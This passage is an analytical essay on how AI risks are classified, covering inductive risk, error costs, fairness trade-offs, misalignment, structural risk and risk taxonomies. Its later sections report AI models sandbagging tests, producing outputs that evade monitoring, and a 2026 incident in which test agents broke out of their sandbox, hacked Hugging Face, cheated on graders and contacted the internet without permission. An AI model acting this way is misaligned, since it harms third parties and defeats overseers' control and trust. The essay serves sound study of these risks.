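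On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars. Its filing said the controls on Autosteer "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. The recall treated the car's failure to prevent misuse by drivers as a defect. Tesla's remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings. The news site Teslarati also lists extra checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and suspension from the feature for repeatedly failing to pay attention. In Guide 51's terms, these are mostly safeguards and information. A design change could have stopped Autosteer from working on roads it wasn't meant for.

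In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update was enough, after 20 further crashes in cars that had received it (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. Drivers who trust Autopilot too much are probably among the least likely to choose stricter supervision. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), the regulator also tested cars with the cabin camera covered and could not identify any difference between cars with and without the update in when the warnings began.

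The 20 crashes are hard to interpret. They occurred over a little more than four months, which is fewer than five a month. NHTSA had identified 216 crashes of the same three types in roughly the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. The difference might mean that the update helped, but NHTSA did not present the 20 as a complete count or report how far people had driven with Autopilot on.

NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion about whether the Autopilot remedy worked. CBT News reports that the agency has expanded a separate investigation of Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system to about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 98.8% of the recalled cars had received the update by January 2026. To find out whether the update worked, the regulator would also need to know how often drivers now look away from the road and how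 many crashes they have per mile with Autopilot on.

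## Can performance be judged without ethical choices?

Even if NHTSA had a reliable crash rate for cars with the Autopilot update, it would still have to decide how many crashes per mile are too many. The division between technical and ethical risks assumes that people can judge a system's performance without taking an ethical position. Philosophers have disputed a similar assumption about science since the late 1940s, and their arguments apply directly to tests of AI.

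### How much evidence is enough?

The best-known argument comes from Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, and Rudner considered this an ethical judgement. We would need stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", and Rudner's reasoning is now called the argument from inductive risk.

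People often overlook this choice because they settle it by convention. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels, such as 5%. The 95% confidence level in the rule of three is also a convention. At 99% confidence, 500 acne prescriptions without an error would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 0.9% instead of 0.6%, and lowering the bound to 0.6% would take about 770 error-free prescriptions. A state could reasonably accept 95% for a skin cream and require 99% for a heart drug, but it would have to justify the difference by the harm each drug could do.

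The philosopher Heather Douglas (not the Douglas of the CSIRO paper) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that such choices also arise long before anyone accepts a result. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists have examined the same slides of the rats' livers at least three times, most recently in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and counted different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists in 1990 couldn't agree on how to classify the growths, so they took a majority vote.

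A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will probably miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. Calling every borderline growth malignant will probably make the rules stricter than necessary. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have fully removed the problem, because the livers of rats given the two higher doses showed visible damage. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

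Evaluators of a sepsis alarm must also decide which patients count as having sepsis. Suppose 16 patients in a trial clearly had it and doctors disagree about eight more. The alarm sounded for 15 of the 16 and three of the eight. Its detection rate is 94% if the evaluators decide that the eight did not have sepsis, and 75% if they decide that all eight did.

### Reporting probabilities instead

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should work out how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Suppose a test suggests that a batch of vaccine contains no live polio virus. A doctor inoculating a child needs to be more certain of this than a vet inoculating a pet monkey. No single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis can suit both, but if the scientist gives them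 the same probability, each can decide what to do. Similarly, the sepsis software could report that a patient has a 20% chance of sepsis and leave the hospital to decide whether that is enough to call a doctor.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who says the probability is 20% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 20%, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, though he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. In practice the objection seems less damaging, because a scientist who is unsure of a number can report a range. The economist Charles Manski defends reporting bounds when the data and credible assumptions don't establish a single figure, in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). For the sepsis trial, the supplier would report a detection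 rate between 71% and 95%. The rate is 71% if, of the eight disputed patients, only the five that the alarm missed had sepsis, and 95% if only the three that it flagged did.

Douglas's stronger answer to Jeffrey is that people make many choices before anyone calculates a probability, and those who use the result never see them. This is a particular problem for AI. A sepsis model learns its probabilities from records in which somebody has already decided who had sepsis, and a nurse who reads "20%" can't tell how that person classified the borderline cases. Reporting a range helps only if the supplier knows which choices mattered and discloses them. If there were many such choices, the range could be too wide to be useful.

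Douglas also points out that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of being wrong. Isaac Levi argued in 1962 that deciding what to believe is different from deciding what to do, and that only the second needs ethical values. Some philosophers still defend that distinction. A physicist who studies atom beams may well be able to judge results without ethical values, but a hospital that tests a sepsis alarm needs them because it is deciding whether to install the alarm.

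### The cost of each kind of error

For an alarm that either sounds or stays silent, a simple formula separates the supplier's job from the hospital's. Suppose the software gives each patient a probability p of having sepsis, and that these probabilities are calibrated, so that 20 of every 100 patients rated 0.2 have it. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. If the alarm sounds, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Sounding the alarm is therefore the cheaper choice when

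p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) explains the standard rule for setting the probability threshold for a decision when one kind of error is worse than the other. The threshold is 0.5 if both errors are equally bad, and 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

Suppose the software gives ten of 1,000 patients an 80% chance of sepsis, 40 a 20% chance and the other 950 a chance of about 0.4%. Eight patients in the first group, eight in the second and four in the third turn out to have sepsis. The table compares the results of the two thresholds, counting the harm from one false alarm as one unit.

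| Result | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases caught | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| False alarms | 2 | 34 |
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 96.2% |
| Total cost if both errors are equally bad | 14 | 38 |
| Total cost if a miss is nine times as bad | 110 | 70 |

Both columns show the same model, but one setting catches 40% of cases and the other 80%. The hospital can't say which setting performs better until it has decided how bad a miss is. Choosing the more accurate setting doesn't avoid this decision, because it means choosing the one that misses 12 patients. An alarm that never sounded would be correct for 98% of these patients, which makes it more accurate than the setting that catches 16 cases.

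In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show that ranking systems by accuracy treats the two kinds of error as equally serious. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the conferences, with a share above 50% at each. Researchers who report only accuracy have therefore judged the two kinds of error equally serious, perhaps without noticing.

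People can disagree widely about the costs. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a study of software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, cites estimates that failing to flag someone who reoffends is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as wrongly flagging someone who doesn't. With calibrated probabilities, the threshold for flagging someone is about 28% at a ratio of 2.6 and about 6% at a ratio of 15. A defendant with a 15% chance of reoffending would be flagged only at the second threshold. Better data on the cost of crime might narrow the range, but someone would still have to compare a victim's injury with an unnecessary prison term.

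The formula also depends on calibration. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that users of a calibrated classifier know how to adjust the threshold when the consequences of errors change or the condition becomes more or less common. If the probabilities are wrong, the threshold no longer has its intended meaning. Suppose the software rates patients at 10% when only 3% of them have sepsis. A hospital that had agreed to accept nine false alarms for each true one in that group would get about 32. The supplier can measure and correct calibration without knowing how bad the hospital considers a miss.

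The formula simplifies by treating every false alarm as equally harmful. After dozens of false alarms, one more may lead nurses to ignore a real case. The hospital should include that effect when it estimates C_FP. It can act on its own estimate only if the supplier provides probabilities or an adjustable threshold, because a fixed threshold already builds in a particular weighting of false alarms against missed cases.

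### Choosing what to predict

A system can have a very low error rate and still predict the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The extra care was for people with complex health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

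The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of risk scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

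The gap arose because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to care, discrimination and mistrust of the health system may all contribute. The software did not use race as an input, but it underestimated how ill Black patients were because it accurately predicted their lower costs.

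The researchers then simulated a selection with no such gap, replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, so it does not estimate what a new prediction model would achieve. To estimate that, the researchers trained three models in the same way, each to predict a different target.

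| What the model predicted | Share of all costs among the top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions among the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The cost model was best at finding expensive patients and the illness model was best at finding ill ones, so comparing their error rates can't establish which patients the hospital should try to find. The manufacturer had some reason to choose cost, since the programme was partly meant to save money and insurers record costs carefully. Counting chronic conditions can miss undiagnosed illnesses in patients who seldom see a doctor. But the researchers also found more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease among Black patients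 with the same scores, so missing diagnoses are unlikely to explain the gap.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the target with a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training process, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors could consider other information before enrolling a patient, but their judgement corrected only a small part of the bias.

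### Two kinds of fairness in conflict

A hospital or court that has chosen its target may also want the system to treat groups equally. Equal treatment can mean several things, and Chouldechova proved that some of them are usually incompatible. Her example was COMPAS, software that American courts used to assess the risk that a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups.

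Both findings were right, and Chouldechova's equation explains how. Let p be the base rate, which is the share of a group that reoffends. Precision is the share of high-risk ratings that are correct. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the software rates low risk, and the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high risk. Then

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

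Suppose the software has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend. The software flags 400 of them as high-risk. For its precision to be 0.8, it must also flag 100 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.20. In the second group, the base rate is 0.2, so 200 people reoffend and the software flags 160 of them. It must then also flag 40 of the other 800, a false positive rate of 0.05. A person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, although the software has the same precision and miss rate for both.

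We could instead require both groups to have a false positive rate and a miss rate of 0.2. In the second group, the software would still flag 160 reoffenders, but it would also flag 160 people who don't reoffend. A high-risk rating would be right 80% of the time in the first group but only 50% in the second. A judge who saw that rating for one defendant from each group would be wrong to treat them as equally likely to reoffend.

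In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. If the software had the same precision and miss rate for both groups, its false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was larger because the software missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of White reoffenders.

If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect system can't have the same precision, miss rate and false positive rate for both. This mathematical result doesn't determine which of the three should differ. As Chouldechova puts it, fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The choice should depend partly on how the rating is used. If a high-risk rating leads to a longer sentence, there is a good case for worrying most about people who are wrongly rated high-risk. If it leads to help with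 housing or treatment, missing someone who needs that help may be the more serious error.

Better prediction can reduce the conflict without ending it. If precision rose to 0.95 and the miss rate stayed at 0.2, the false positive rates would fall to about 0.04 and 0.01. People in the first group would still be four times as likely to get a wrong high-risk rating, but far fewer people in both groups would get one. The base rates also need checking, because Obermeyer and colleagues note that recorded crime partly reflects how closely the police watch a group. Some of the difference between two base rates may therefore come from policing rather than from how people behave.

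### What engineers can settle

Once the hospital has made these choices, whether the alarm meets its requirements is a matter of fact. Suppose that before a trial the hospital writes down what counts as sepsis, how doctors will settle disputed cases, which threshold the alarm will use, and how many misses and false alarms are acceptable. A manager who wants to save money and a nurse who fears missing a patient should then get the same count of misses and false alarms. Douglas finds value judgements at every stage of research but still accepts that wanting something to be true is not evidence for it.

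That is a good reason to keep a separate technical category. Paul Hoyningen-Huene (2023) explains in *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* that the ideal of value-free science keeps non-scientific values out of judgements about evidence but allows them to influence which topics scientists study. A defender of the category could likewise treat the choice of target and costs as a decision made before measurement. Utah did roughly this when it set a 98% agreement requirement for Legion's AI in advance. Someone can check by counting whether the AI meets the requirement, but counting could not have shown that 98% was the right figure to require.

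Fixing the requirements in advance is difficult. An alarm that catches 16 of 20 cases has an estimated detection rate of 80%, with a 95% interval from about 58% to 92%. If the hospital requires 75%, it must decide whether the estimate is enough or the whole interval must be above 75%. This is Rudner's problem again, but the hospital can also settle it before the trial. Unforeseen cases are more difficult. The pathologists who examined the rat livers disagreed about how to apply written standards for classifying growths.

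Philosophers also disagree about how far ethical values influence the learning itself. Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that values enter through choices in an algorithm's design, as well as through the data and the final decision. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, considers some arguments of this kind too quick, because designers can have reasons for their choices that concern only good prediction. But he agrees that acting on those reasons inevitably brings in other values. For example, designers may sensibly prefer a simpler model to avoid learning from chance patterns, but that model may then miss a real pattern that affects only a few patients.

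The defence therefore covers less than "performance" suggests, because it applies to whether a system meets a stated requirement but not to whether the requirement is a good one. NIST partly recognised this in a 2022 draft that described thresholds as a mix of technical factors and human values. The health software would have passed a test of whether it predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, but predicting costs more accurately would not have corrected its bias. Before engineers run such a test, they need someone who knows the patients to question whether cost is the right thing to predict.

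## Which risks are neither technical failure nor human wrongdoing?

The health software pursued the target its manufacturer had chosen, although that target, predicted cost, was a poor one. An AI system can also end up pursuing an aim that nobody chose, which researchers call misalignment. An "aim" here means an outcome that the system's behaviour keeps steering towards even when circumstances change, whether or not the system has awareness or feelings.

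Misalignment is hard to classify as a technical or ethical risk because a misaligned system may do its work well and reliably, and its developers may have taken reasonable care. Competition between companies or countries is also hard to classify because it can lead to harm even when every system works as intended and nobody wants the result.

### Misaligned systems can pass their tests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways misalignment arises. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. A system may also learn the wrong goal from good training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the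 agent ignored it and went to the old location.

Suppose the researchers had tested that agent on 1,000 new levels with the coin in its usual place, and it had succeeded every time. By the rule of three, its failure rate on such levels would probably be below 0.3%. But the researchers could not have told from this test whether the agent was heading for the coin or for the place where it usually sits, because both aims produce the same behaviour when the coin is there.

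Testing a language model for misalignment is hard because the model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. If a model behaves differently during tests, more tests of the same kind won't reveal how it behaves in use.

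Misalignment can reasonably be called a technical risk because it has a cause inside the system and the usual remedies are engineering ones, such as more varied training and closer monitoring. Pan and colleagues would call the coin agent unreliable because it didn't do what its developers intended.

Misalignment may need a separate category because methods that work for ordinary errors may not work for it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the approach of the AI company Google DeepMind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They say that a system makes a mistake when it causes harm without knowing that it will, and is misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. They use "know" very broadly, so even a learned "instinctive" bias can count. For example, an AI that runs a power grid might overload a line because it has no information that the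 line needs maintenance. Better information would prevent that mistake, but it wouldn't help if the AI already had the information and overloaded the line anyway.

Shah and colleagues recommend treating a model as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring, in case training has failed to align it. Improving a misaligned model's performance could increase the risk, because a more capable system can pursue an unwanted aim more effectively. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that penalising bad behaviour can also lead models to produce outputs that evade monitoring.

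Both arguments are sound, but a separate category is more useful for planning tests. A team that checks only error rates could approve a misaligned system even if it measured those rates correctly.

Reducing misalignment can also increase the risk of misuse, because a system that does exactly what its user wants will do so for a criminal too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, though they think alignment doesn't have to have this effect. Their argument concerns future systems with general intelligence, but a developer could already check whether a change that makes a model more obedient also makes it more useful to an attacker.

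### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that people who divide AI risks into accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step before the harm. They proposed also looking at structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings that make harmful decisions more likely. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This may have helped turn a crisis into a large war, although historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

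AI could put governments under similar pressure. Nuclear deterrence depends on each country being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made missiles and submarines easier to find, a government that wanted only to defend itself might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. In that case, AI would have raised the risk of war even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that nobody knows how plausible this scenario is.

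Competition also affects how people build and use AI. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, said he thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from acting at "machine speed". If every country follows that rule, one country's adoption of these weapons could lead all the others to adopt them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe attribute Uber's decision to disable emergency braking partly to career and market pressure.

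One test for a structural risk is whether changing one person's behaviour would make much difference. Suppose two companies sell sepsis alarms, and each can launch now or spend another six months on testing. If both test, each earns $10 million. If both launch now, each earns $8 million, because early failures make hospitals wary. If only one launches now, it earns $14 million and the other earns $4 million. Each company does better by launching now, whatever its rival does, so both launch and each earns $2 million less than if both had tested.

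A manager who tested the alarm would cost her company $4 million, and most hospitals would buy the rival company's untested alarm. A rule requiring both companies to test would protect patients and raise both companies' profits. But these incentives don't excuse the managers, since a court can find an entire industry negligent.

With more companies, changing one of them makes even less difference. Suppose 20 companies each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 64%. Making one company perfectly safe would lower it only to 62%, while a rule that halved every company's chance would lower it to 40%.

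Sometimes an AI system causes harm and it is hard to find anyone who was careless. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by over $1 trillion in minutes, before people reversed the damage. A regulator who had examined each algorithm separately might have found nothing wrong.

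Structural causes can also contribute to ordinary accidents and misuse. Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, therefore describe structure mainly as a way of looking at risks, not as a fixed list of them. On this view, it is useful to ask how much a particular risk would fall if incentives improved, but it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

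### Is "accident or misuse" the right question?

Krueger (2023) made a stronger objection in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He expects most existential risk ("x-risk") from AI, including the risk of human extinction, to be structural, as with climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but people may accept some chance of it in return for a large personal benefit. He thinks "accident" makes the result sound unpredictable and "misuse" makes it sound like the work of a villain, so neither word describes reckless deployment under competitive pressure.

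Several people disagreed in the comments. Steven Byrnes wanted a simple way to say that an AI might kill everyone even though the people who switched it on did not want that. He found that newcomers kept assuming he meant villains, however often he explained. Rob Bensinger also thought it natural to ask whether the developers intended the outcome. He would call it an accident if a would-be dictator lost control of his AI, because the dictator's wishes would make no difference to what happened.

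Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's first author, said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, while "structural" can suggest that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but replied that talk of accidents may lead people to think developers just need to be more careful, when the incentives push them to be less careful.

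Much of this disagreement is about what "accident" means, but Byrnes also raised a case that fits neither "accident" nor "misuse". Two countries at war each use an AI to win, and all of humanity dies in the crossfire. Each AI did what its generals wanted, and neither side necessarily meant to misuse it. Byrnes agreed that "accident versus misuse" is a poor way to divide existential risks from AI, but he still thought it was usually clear whether an AI had done what its designers intended. Krueger was less sure, because the generals had not intended human extinction.

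A comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post takes a better set of distinctions from law. Suppose a supplier sells a sepsis alarm that misses sepsis in many old patients.

| Degree of fault | What it would mean for the supplier |
|---|---|
| Intent | It wants old patients to come to harm |
| Oblique intent | It knows that they will, but has another purpose |
| Recklessness | It knows that they might, and sells the alarm anyway |
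| Negligence | It should have known that they might |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected it to know |

Byrnes and Bensinger focus mostly on separating intended harm from everything else, while Krueger focuses mostly on the three degrees between intent and accident. A regulator needs both distinctions, because a supplier that knew of the danger should not receive the same penalty as one that could not have known. But Bensinger gave a good reason not to use these labels for everything. An engineer who doesn't feel reckless may decide that "recklessness risk" is somebody else's problem, and a debate about people's states of mind can distract from what is wrong with the system.

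Identifying exactly what people did wrong may still explain only part of the harm. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) imagines a businessman called Bob who can buy an AI that plans business strategy. It will make his company thrive, but he suspects that in a few hundred years such systems will control everything. He buys it anyway, and eventually the AI systems spend all the world's resources on keeping certain businesses nominally successful. This outcome required both an AI with an aim that nobody else shared and a buyer who knowingly accepted the consequences. Legislators may also have contributed by accident when they left the decision to people like Bob. The story is deliberately extreme, but businesses already accept long-term harm to others when they burn fossil fuels.

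### Schemes with more than two categories

Critch and Russell try to cover every kind of harm AI could do to society as a whole. They sort risks by accountability, asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together, and whether the harm was deliberate. This produces six types: diffusion of responsibility, bigger effects than expected, worse effects than expected, wilful indifference, use as a weapon by criminals, and use as a weapon by states.

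One of their stories describes a helper that drafts email replies. The company rewards it whenever a user sends its draft. It gets more rewards when it makes users nervous about offending people, so it gradually makes them distrustful. The company didn't intend this, so the story is an example of a worse-than-expected effect. If managers learned of the effect and kept the helper because it was profitable, the same software would become a case of wilful indifference.

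That type fills the gap that Krueger complained about, but it also makes the scheme harder to apply. An investigator can test the email helper without knowing what its managers knew, but must find that out to choose between the two types. Critch and Russell themselves warn that a scheme can cover every case and still be useless, such as one that sorts harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month.

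DeepMind's scheme groups risks into four areas by the kind of response they need. Shah and colleagues recommend restricting access to dangerous abilities for misuse, and better training and close monitoring for misalignment. They think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, works well for mistakes, and that structural risks often need new norms or institutions. They stress that the four areas don't cover everything and that they overlap. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help steal a copy of the AI.

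None of the four areas covers developer negligence. If a company ignored signs that its model was misaligned, the scheme would direct attention to the model rather than the company. This may be acceptable for DeepMind, which uses the scheme to choose its own technical safeguards, but it would be a serious omission for a regulator.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable output and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. This grouping makes sense for asking whether a system did what people wanted, but it puts a chatbot that invents a fact in the same category as one that conceals its abilities, although the two need different tests. Loss of control may not even be a malfunction, since the report notes that somebody could design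 or instruct a system to escape control.

"Systemic" refers to the effects of widespread use of AI, such as lost jobs and weaker critical thinking, which is not quite the same as "structural". The report treats competition mainly as a pressure on developers to put speed ahead of safety.

| Case | Critch and Russell | Shah and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI overloads a power line by mistake | Worse than expected, if the damage is large enough | Mistakes | Malfunctions |
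| An AI pursues an aim its developer didn't want | Usually worse than expected | Misalignment | Malfunctions |
| A company ignores a known danger for profit | Wilful indifference | No separate area | No separate category |
| Many companies' systems interact harmfully | Diffusion of responsibility | Structural risks | Closest to systemic risks |
| A criminal uses AI to attack someone | Criminal weaponisation | Misuse | Malicious use |

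### How experts rate these risks

A risk that is hard to classify may still be large. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own, and it ran for three rounds between September and November 2025.

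For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The worst level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The Binance theft, at about $6.3 billion, would fall one level lower. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm in two scenarios, one where organisations and governments add no new safeguards and one where they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts.

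| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts therefore considered misalignment and competition nearly as likely to cause a catastrophe as deliberate attacks. They put the probability for false or misleading information, which is closer to an ordinary reliability problem, at 12.8%. The uncertainty range for that figure overlaps considerably with the one for competition, so the difference between the two estimates may not mean much.

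The experts lowered their estimate for competition by more than half when they assumed safeguards, a larger proportion than for the other three risks. They may have thought that rules could work well against a race between companies. However, they had to imagine the safeguards themselves, and Saeri and colleagues can't tell whether such reductions reflect confidence in safeguards or only a high starting point.

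The percentages are opinions, not measured frequencies, and may well be too high. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than most. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The percentages can't meaningfully be added together, because the risks overlap. "Dangerous capabilities", for example, covers abilities that could do harm through misuse, misalignment or plain failure.

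For most risks, the experts assigned the main responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down to improve safety bears the burden, while other people get most of the benefit. They also warn that when many organisations share responsibility, none may act on it.

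### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models left the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The press and the company described the event differently. In *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, Fatimah (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called it a "significant security incident". The headline of Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) made it sound like an accident.

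"By mistake" fairly describes OpenAI's part, since the company had not wanted its models to attack anyone. It describes the models' part less well, at least in Shah and colleagues' sense of the word. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one AI agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but might still achieve the goal. Other agents declined to take part.

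OpenAI's account contains strong evidence of misalignment. The agents tried to cheat by looking on Hugging Face for answers to the test. Complex cheating had become more common during one of the main model's training runs, and the training had rewarded it. The agents also rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the models "hyperfocused" on finding a solution.

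Many agents already had the right answer but kept working for days because they expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader didn't check this, so the test could have counted cheating as success.

The incident can also be read as mainly a failure of isolation, with the models doing roughly what the test encouraged. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes an expert, Shea-Blymyer, who compared the test to telling a student to "do bad things", locking the room and leaving for the weekend. OpenAI had tested the isolation beforehand, but the models found flaws that nobody knew about. The company had also switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

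OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT setup could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise its systems during this test. Isolation would still be necessary. If the setup's safeguards reduced a model's breakout attempts from one task in ten to one in 1,000, there would still be about a 59% chance of at least one attempt over 898 independent tasks.

Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face regardless of the models' goals, but it would have left unexplained why they kept looking for a way out. It also would not have stopped them from cheating on tasks that didn't require escaping.

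The evidence for negligence mainly concerns what OpenAI's staff knew. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that signs of trouble came well before the attack. According to OpenAI's own account, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission as early as late May. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff made repairs. The staff leading that response did not know how significant the agents' messages were, and testing resumed.

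OpenAI also had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. Under Douglas and colleagues' standard for blame, the warnings in May and the unused monitoring are good evidence against OpenAI. In its defence, the particular flaws were unknown, and warnings are easier to recognise afterwards. OpenAI concedes that some of the warnings should have led to an earlier response. This is an admission of poor procedures, but it doesn't settle whether the company was legally negligent.

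Carelessness at one company is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has described similar incidents, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. This pattern is consistent with flaws in shared training methods and with competitive pressure to work quickly, but it doesn't prove either. METR wants companies to log such incidents and have the worst ones investigated, preferably by independent researchers, to find out how training led to the behaviour.

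The incident also made part of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* outdated. In February, the report judged that AI agents could not yet work autonomously for long enough, or combine enough abilities in real settings, to pose a risk of loss of control. Five months later, OpenAI's agents spent days working together against real systems. OpenAI stopped them, so the incident was not a loss of control as the report defines it.

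In response, OpenAI is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and building stronger barriers between its tests and the internet. When its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
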